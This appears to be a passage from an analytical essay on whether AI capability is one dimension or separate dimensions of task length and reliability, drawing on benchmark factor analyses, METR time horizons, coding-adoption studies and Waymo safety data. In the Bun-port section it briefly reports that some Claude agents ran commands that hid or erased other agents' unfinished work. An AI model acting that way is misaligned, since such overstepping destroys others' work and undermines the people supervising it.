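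Zhu's result suggests that a single index leaves out a little information. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for only about half of the variation in scores, and the second is at the edge of what random data could produce. Systems rank high on the second component if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or building a factory in the game Factorio, and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

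This component seems more likely to reflect the priorities of particular companies than a general trade-off between length and reliability. The five systems that rank highest on it are all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The agentic tasks at one end take many dependent steps, which fits length capability, but the vision and mathematics tests at the other end have no particular connection with low error tolerance.

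The reason the first component is so large matters for investment. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and developers pay to develop them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a race reversal is possible only in the contingent one, where a developer can improve one ability without another.

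Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries stronger evidence, but still inconclusive, since training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance on others.

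Krakauer looked for specialisation by subtracting the first component and correlating what was left. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialised abilities hidden beneath the general factor. But the subtraction itself produces this average. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so each system's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and a system above average on one benchmark has to be below average on others. For five benchmarks with equal weights and equal remaining variation, the average correlation is always −0.25.

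In the individual correlations, scores on competition mathematics correlated with scores on graduate-level science questions, and scores on school arithmetic correlated with scores on short programming exercises. This looks more like a division between hard and easy problems than one between long tasks and error-intolerant ones. Only 19 systems had all five scores, so the pattern could also be peculiar to that sample.

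The number of factors can depend on how researchers express the scores. Kearns first found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation and was related to model size. After converting the scores to log-odds and adjusting for model size, Kearns found three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Converting the scores without adjusting for size gave almost the same three factors, so the conversion seems to have mattered more. In Zhu's data, though, the same conversion raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. The exact share in any one study is therefore not very informative.

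An analysis of individual answers avoids some of these problems. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the answers of more than 4,000 models to questions from six benchmarks to compare six possible structures. The best predictions of answers left out of the analysis came from a structure with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. Here are three of the structures they compared:

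| Structure | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 90% | 0.23 |
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 95% | 0.22 |
| One general factor plus six benchmark factors | 95% | 0.21 |

The benchmark factors improved the ranking of answers more than the general factor did. However, a structure with six unrelated factors doesn't explain the correlations between benchmarks, and it had the worst overall fit of the six structures. A more flexible structure, in which the benchmark factors could also correlate with each other, fitted the original data slightly better than the winning structure but ranked left-out answers correctly only 77% of the time. Adding dimensions can easily make a model worse at predicting new scores even when it improves the fit to old ones.

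These results contradict a strict single index, but they don't show that the missing dimensions are length and reliability. A benchmark factor might reflect a subject, a style of question or practice on similar questions. Many of the 4,000 models are also modified copies of a few originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 separately developed models would.

### Errors that count the same

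A strong general factor in these studies doesn't rule out a role for error tolerance, because the tests barely differ in how much error they tolerate. Factor analysis can find only abilities that the tests measure separately, and most benchmarks count the share of correct answers and treat every mistake alike. Suppose two systems each get 190 of 200 questions about medical doses right. Both score 95%, even if one system's ten mistakes are slightly low doses and the other's are fatal overdoses.

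Benchmarks also usually give every system the same number of attempts and the same feedback, so the table doesn't show which systems would lose the most if they couldn't retry. In any case, a single index can include error tolerance in its thresholds.

One of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's study, AA-Omniscience, tests broad knowledge and deducts marks when a system makes up an answer. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, it fell mainly on the same factor as Terminal-Bench and GDPval, which test long agentic tasks. This is a small point against the two-dimensional account, because we might expect the test to stand apart from those tasks if reliability were a separate capability. However, the result comes from one test, in an analysis with more factors than parallel analysis supports. A system can also do well on such a test by declining to answer, which isn't an option halfway through a driving manoeuvre.

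Benchmarks are also too short to measure very high reliability. On a 200-question test, a system that gets 99.9% of questions right has about an 82% chance of a perfect score, and one that gets 99.99% right has about a 98% chance. Both would usually get a perfect score, even though the first makes ten times as many mistakes. Ho and colleagues also point out that errors in some tests' answer keys limit how high a system can score.

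Taken literally, the Epoch Capabilities Index's formula implies that going from 99% to 99.9% on a benchmark requires a rise of about 2.3 / α_b points on the index, where α_b is the benchmark's slope. Each further nine requires the same rise. That is about 11 points with ARC-AGI's slope and 29 with WeirdML's, compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If each point on the index takes about the same amount of work, then so does each nine on a given benchmark, which agrees with Karpathy's "march of nines".

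But the scores can't confirm this. Epoch AI treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9% before fitting the index, and a standard of one failure in a million requires 99.9999%.

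## Experiments that vary task length and required reliability

Researchers come closer to separating length from error tolerance when they change a task's length, run the same task many times, or let a system correct its mistakes.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. METR then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

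ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. METR fits α and β separately for each system. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the values of t at which p equals 50% and 80%.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends only on β, which averaged about 0.6 in METR's earlier data on software and research tasks. At that value, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%, and the 50% horizon is about five times as long as the 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported ratios of four to six.

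METR's figures for three of Anthropic's models include much wider gaps:

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, older suite | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older suite | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, current suite, February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

The last row predates a correction by METR (2026) that lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the ratio for Opus 4.6 may now be smaller.

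All of these figures are imprecise. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR gave a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. The current suite is larger, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the suite can no longer reliably measure the strongest systems.

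### What a constant failure rate would predict

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained agents' lower success on METR's longer tasks by a constant rate of fatal errors per minute that a human would need for the task. Under this model, an agent's half-life is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

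If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T₅₀). The length at which the agent succeeds with probability p is therefore

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This makes the 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

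Under this model, task length and reliability reflect a single capability. With horizons doubling every seven months, each extra nine of reliability at a fixed task length would take about two years, which would fit Karpathy's "march of nines".

The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR measured 15 minutes. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data. For Opus 4.5, it predicts 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27.

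### Why the measured gap is wider

One possible reason for the wide gap is that agents fail less often after the early part of a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate rise or fall over time. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is lower. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI system, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Because of the AI estimates, Ord gave up the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

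But differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails 15% of tasks whatever their length, perhaps because they need a tool it can't use, and has a constant failure rate on the rest. Its 80% horizon would be about a ninth of its 50% horizon, even though its failure rate never falls during any task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves more generally that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could have produced METR's fitted curve whenever the curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. The curves for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 meet this condition.

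Repeated runs show that such differences between tasks are large. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would have been only about 60% if METR's curve had given the right success rate for every task and runs had been independent.

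This limits how much retries can help. If a system had a 50% chance of success on every task, a second attempt would raise its success rate to 75%. With a pattern like GPT-5's, and a 50% chance on the third of tasks with mixed results, a second attempt would raise the overall rate only from 50% to 58%.

Requiring repeated success also shortens the horizon less than the constant-rate model implies. Under that model, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as completing one task four times as long, so the horizon for four straight successes should be four times shorter. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This could mean that failures become more frequent as a task goes on, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves suggest, or that difficulty rises faster than human time.

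It is hard to tell from the horizons whether reliability has fallen behind. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 4.9 and the 80% horizon by only 1.8, but METR warned in a January note that its two-parameter curve doesn't fit the two horizons independently. Better results on long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if results on short tasks haven't changed. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, used a different model and got 80% horizons about twice as long for recent systems. That would lower the ratio of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon to between five and six.

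Nguyen and Fithian's comparison of models also supports a single index. They replaced METR's separate β for each system with one shared value, and this predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared β, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every system, so the 50% horizon determines the 80% horizon. If systems differed widely in reliability at a given horizon, separate values should have helped. But separate values could also have predicted worse because there were too few tasks to estimate them precisely.

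They also found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 both fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in estimated ability can change the horizon a lot.

### Comparing software with driving

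METR's July 2025 comparison of domains, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, used results from nine existing benchmarks, plus data on Tesla's driving software. These are its estimates for the best systems of early 2025:

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
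| Tesla's driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

The horizons are now out of date. METR's January 2026 note again reported the gap for visual computer use and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR does not appear to have published a newer driving series.

Computer use shows that task length alone doesn't decide what AI can do, but error tolerance doesn't obviously explain the gap either. OSWorld is one of the two benchmarks, and its creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. That points to poor perception or tools, and a wrong click is often easy to undo.

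For driving, METR measured the mean time between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of one every 100 hours, the car has a 50% chance of driving 69 hours without a failure and a 99% chance of driving one hour without a failure. A lower failure rate lengthens both times by the same factor. The Tesla series therefore measures reliability in units of time and can't show whether reliability and task length are separate capabilities.

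The difference in speed is still large. At Tesla's rate, failures become ten times rarer in about five and a half years, whereas a horizon that doubles every four months grows tenfold in just over a year. We would expect this if reliability is harder to improve than task length. But Tesla's software and the language models are different systems, with different training data and hardware, so the comparison can't show whether either system improved faster in task length than in reliability.

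METR also found domains where the length of the material hardly matters. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suggests that a longer video doesn't require many more steps, since the system still answers only one question. This supports defining horizon by dependent steps rather than duration.

### Running the same task again

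In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, such as changing a flight booking or issuing a refund. The τ-bench paper introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task.

An average score can hide large differences in this measure. Suppose two agents both average 60%. A steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task. If a job requires five successes in a row on the same task, the steady agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and the erratic agent on 8%. If a perfect checker allows up to five attempts, the steady agent still solves 60%, but the erratic agent solves 99%. Which agent is better depends on how much error the job tolerates, and a single index can't reflect this because it ranks the agents the same way for every job.

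*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences among 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and work with files, and 26 τ-bench tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, changed the format of the tools, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

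They scored four aspects of reliability. Consistency is how similar repeated runs are, and robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. Their overall reliability score averages the first three. Over 24 months of releases, that score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more.

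The models' confidence came noticeably closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

However, the consistency score doesn't measure the kind of reliability that matters for adoption. For a task that a system completes in a fraction p of its runs, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². A weak model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and always fails the rest gets a perfect score of 1, while a model that solves each task in four out of five runs gets 0.36. Yet on a randomly chosen task, the second model has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row and the weak model has a 10% chance, so a customer who needs repeated success should prefer the second. The overall consistency measure also rewards agents for taking the same route each time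 and for using similar amounts of computing power, which many customers wouldn't care about.

The safety results come closer to measuring error tolerance, because they distinguish harmful mistakes from harmless ones. On τ-bench, an AI judge checked for four kinds of violation, including wrong charges and unauthorised changes. The newest leading models committed markedly fewer violations, and the most capable models from each company complied best. Reliability has lagged average success on some measures, particularly consistency, but harmful errors have fallen as models have improved. The study used only 26 tasks, too few to show how often rare, severe mistakes occur.

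*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators also measure recoverability in systems that act on the outside world. This would bring tests closer to measuring error tolerance.

### Making a task longer without making its steps harder

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in many ways besides length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided this by building a task from identical steps. They gave a language model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

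They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families on 100 samples, without letting the models reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a mistake-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the history caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose. Very large models lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct history, but planted mistakes still made them less accurate.

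These results support the idea that task length limits models separately from the difficulty of each step, because the models got worse even though every step was equally hard. But this limit may apply only to some models. When Sinha and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable however many earlier answers were wrong.

They also measured how many steps a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. If failures are independent and equally likely at each step, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Under that assumption, the model with the most reliable steps also completes the most steps, and one number is enough to describe both reliability and task length.

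The single-turn test has an important weakness as a measure of horizon. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model could split the list into parts, add each part, and combine the totals. This makes the task more like a batch of separate sums than a chain of dependent steps.

### Retries and checks with the same model

Sinha and colleagues also tried to improve results without changing the underlying model. Taking a majority vote over several attempts only slightly increased the number of steps the models could complete. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully stop earlier mistakes from causing later ones. Removing old answers from the record worked better, which suggests that seeing earlier mistakes hurt the models more than checking for them helped.

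Whether an agent can recover may also depend on how it chooses its actions. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared methods in environments where the same action always has the same result. Agents that picked whichever next step looked best, or that kept several promising sequences of actions under consideration, rarely recovered from an early mistake. Agents that first evaluated where each action would lead recovered consistently, wherever the first mistake occurred. *LEAD* (2026) reports that models can carry out long tasks stably only if someone first breaks the tasks into parts.

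Agents seem to handle mistakes much better when the mistakes are easy to detect. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiment, most models performed almost as well when tools failed as when they worked. A failed tool usually returns an error message or nothing at all, so the agent can detect the failure and try again, whereas nothing flags a wrong number in a running total. This fits the theory that retries help only when a system detects its errors.

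None of these experiments varies length and error tolerance independently. METR varies length across different tasks, but it reads the 50% and 80% results off the same fitted curve. Sinha and colleagues control length precisely but don't vary how many errors the task allows. Rabanser and colleagues vary the conditions and use GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, but its harder tasks differ in more than length. They found no systematic link between robustness and difficulty. This is only weak evidence that the two are separate, because most models scored near the maximum for coping with failed tools.

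A researcher could come much closer to the experiment proposed in *The Task Frontier Race* by adding a checker to the running-total task and giving each model chains of several lengths, with zero, one or two retries. Each step would also have to depend on the previous result, so that models couldn't split the work.

### The cost of measuring very high reliability

The same experiment couldn't easily test for the reliability that medicine or driving requires. METR estimates in its January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than the whole current suite contains. This agrees with a simple calculation, in which a system that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure.

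If METR divided tasks lasting from one minute to about 17 hours into five bands, each covering a fourfold range, it would need 1,500 tasks, or 300 in each band. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically gets about four human attempts per task. At that rate, timing people on the 300 longest tasks would take roughly 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. A 99.9% standard would need about ten times as many tasks.

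The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% had faulty instructions or wrong answer keys, even a perfect system would score 98%, and METR would estimate every system's 99% horizon as zero. Rerunning a smaller set of tasks wouldn't solve the problem, because a system that solves a task once usually solves it again, and the failures that matter may come from kinds of task the test never included.

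## Deployment records in coding and driving

Everyday use provides far more attempts than any test suite. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, enough to measure events that happen less than once in a million miles. Software companies also have records of a great deal of work, but these mostly cover how much code people produce with AI and contain much less about how often it fails.

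### How much code AI writes

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated functions (small blocks of code) in the programming language Python. They applied it to over 30 million changes by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States.

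Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) searched for traces of AI in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code) had such traces. The true share is probably higher, since programmers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored by April 2026.

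Google says its Chrome, Ads and Search teams used its Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors (Free Press Journal, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). Without a definition of an error or a comparison group, the claim is weak evidence that AI made the code more reliable.

None of these figures separates code that a person checked line by line from code that nobody read, so the share of AI-written code can be high even when developers still depend heavily on human checks.

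### From more code to more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted up to three generations of AI coding tools. The first completes code as the programmer types, the second works alongside the programmer, and the third works alone until it finishes a task. The study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier.

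The first generation raised the number of commits by about 40%. A commit is a small, reversible change to a project. The cumulative gain was about 140% with the second generation and 180% with the third. But the combined effect of all three shrinks on the way from writing code to releasing a product:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
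| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also tracked new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen in three of them, but their total use in the first three months after launch hasn't risen in any. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

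The researchers attribute the shrinking effect to work that people still do at later stages, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human time. If the two inputs start out equally important at some stage, doubling the supply of code would raise that stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

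The two-dimensional account can explain this pattern, because programmers can easily undo a commit, whereas a release exposes customers to any mistakes. But a release also takes longer than a commit, so a model that ranks tasks by length alone predicts the same pattern, as does one in which AI is equally good at every stage and people run out of time. The drop from 180% to 30% matters for economic forecasts, but it doesn't favour either account of capability.

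### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

The main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at 1.46 times, because it excludes changes that affected the whole company at once. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither result was significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. They also regard the company as close to a best case, since it did not limit spending on AI tools.

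The extra code doesn't seem to have caused an obvious rise in failures. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, but the share that engineers merged also fell, from 91% to 85%. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new AI-written ones. Counting reversals also leaves out defects that nobody has noticed yet.

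Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Less human review may have been acceptable because the stakes were low, since engineers can usually reverse a bad change to an online service quickly. But the number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the company may have cut back on review because it had too few reviewers.

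*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a weaker version of this pattern. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

In He and colleagues' data, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older repositories at the same company, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. This is the most useful comparison in the data because the employer and the law were the same in both cases. The older code may tolerate less error because more customers depend on it, or it may require longer chains of reasoning because more of its parts depend on each other. However, the newer code also uses more modern technology, and the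 study measured neither error tolerance nor the length of reasoning required.

A sharper comparison would be between ordinary software and software for medical devices, aircraft or payments, where programmers may use the same languages but mistakes do much more harm. If AI spread more slowly there for tasks of the same length, that would count against a model based only on task length, although certification rules could also cause a delay. None of the studies above makes this comparison, and Demirer and colleagues' data leave out enterprise and internal software, which probably includes much of the relevant code.

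### A port that relied on tests

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is an unusually clear example of how checks can extend what AI does. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using an Anthropic model to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner isn't a neutral observer, because he created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

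Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time and finished the port in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. For each file, one copy wrote the new code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, so they were less likely to accept the writer's assumptions.

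The agents then ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. On the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number had fallen to 23. As the theory of retries requires, the tests exposed errors while the agents could still fix them, before the new version reached users.

Sumner also had to keep the agents from doing lasting damage. Early on, some ran commands that hid or erased other agents' unfinished changes, so he revised the instructions to forbid those commands. This made the task more tolerant of error without any change to the model.

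Even so, 19 known regressions got through, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust leaves certain debugging checks, and any code inside them, out of the version that users run, whereas Zig still runs that code. An agent that doesn't know this would probably repeat the mistake on every retry.

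Some outside evidence suggests that the port works in practice. Willison (2026), a programmer, inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a then-unreleased version of Bun inside. This supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code had been using the Rust port since June.

The port is weaker evidence of length capability than a year of human work might suggest. The agents could translate most of the 1,448 files separately by following shared instructions, so the job was more like a large batch of separate tasks than one long chain of dependent steps. They also had a finished program to copy, and designing one of that size from scratch would be a much harder test of length capability.

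### How far driverless cars have spread

Waymo started as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By September 2, 2026, it served the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

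California's regulator publishes more detailed figures, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier.

Waymo's driverless cars still do a tiny part of all driving. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period, so Waymo's cars drove roughly one mile in 4,400. They covered more than four times as many miles in the next eighteen months, but that was probably still well under 1% of driving in those places.

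Operators are hard to compare because US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars that a person would probably have reported to the police. Without mileage, nobody can tell from these counts whether either company's cars were safer than Waymo's or than human drivers. The safety record below therefore covers only Waymo, which may be a favourable case, since companies with poor results have less reason to publish them.

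Regulation affects where Waymo can grow. In mid-August 2026, California approved its expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, and the area in its filings grew from five counties to 18. Within about three weeks, Waymo began opening rides to the public in San Diego. The timing suggests that waiting for the permit had delayed the launch, but the company's own schedule may have mattered as much, because it opened Denver and Tampa on the same day and neither needed California's approval.

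Adoption also depends on demand and logistics. Waymo's California rides fell 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though its cars drove 18% more miles. The share of miles without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that Waymo may have been recovering from a pause of more than two months in freeway driving. If the fleet did outgrow demand, more reliable cars alone would not have solved the problem.

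### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo compares its crash rates through June 2026 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is the least precise because it reflects only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. If the estimate for human drivers is exact, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

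Waymo adjusts the crash rates for human drivers to match the streets its cars use. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The human rates exclude freeways, so the comparison can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer there.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, sorts crashes into eleven types. In the latest figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than for human drivers, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% rarer. A car has limited control over whether someone hits it from behind, so the total may make Waymo's own mistakes seem to injure people more often than they do.

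IIHS used its own method to decide which crashes a person would have reported. It found 68% fewer such crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco, there were 35% fewer. IIHS did the analysis, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the reports of its own crashes.

These records measure a level of reliability that benchmarks can't. Waymo's cars have about one crash with a reported injury per 1.5 million miles. The average passenger trip in California is 4.25 miles, so about one trip in 350,000 has such a crash, a success rate of 99.9997%. The corresponding figure for human drivers is about 99.998%. Epoch AI's index treats all scores above 99.9% as the same, so it would score both the same as a driver that had an injury crash once in every 1,000 trips.

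Proving this kind of reliability takes time even if a car already has it. Human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 5 million miles. To be 95% confident that a car does better, a company would need about 14 million miles without such a crash. Karpathy's flawless ride in 2014 therefore provided almost no evidence about whether the car was ready. A software company can often release a change to a few users and withdraw it if something goes wrong, so it needs less evidence beforehand.

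### With and without a person to catch errors

Driver assistance comes closest to keeping the task the same while changing how much error is acceptable. Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, which includes Ford's BlueCruise, a person must stay alert and be ready to take over at all times. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions.

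The two-dimensional account predicts that Level 2 systems will spread before driverless cars, because an attentive driver can correct a mistake before it causes a crash. IIHS describes Level 2 systems as widely available to the public, whereas Waymo's service covers 14 cities. But cost and regulation may also explain this difference. Driverless cars need expensive sensors and, unlike Level 2 cars, permission to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

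Level 3 is an intermediate case in which a person must sit in the driver's seat and take over on request, but doesn't have to watch the road constantly. Such cars are very rare. One plausible reason is that a driver who has been reading takes too long to react to a sudden danger, so the car must be nearly as reliable as a driverless one. A human check makes a task more tolerant of errors only if the person can act in time.

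Supervision can also get worse as systems improve. According to IIHS, monotony tires drivers, and many trust the technology too much. Reviewers at the company in the study by He and colleagues likewise approved more and more changes without comment. If people pay less attention as errors become rarer, the remaining errors are more likely to get through.

Driverless cars still depend on people. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one stop every 200 miles. Waymo reported 201 collisions that quarter, including the slightest contact, or about one every 166,000 miles. Remote help was about 800 times as common as collisions.

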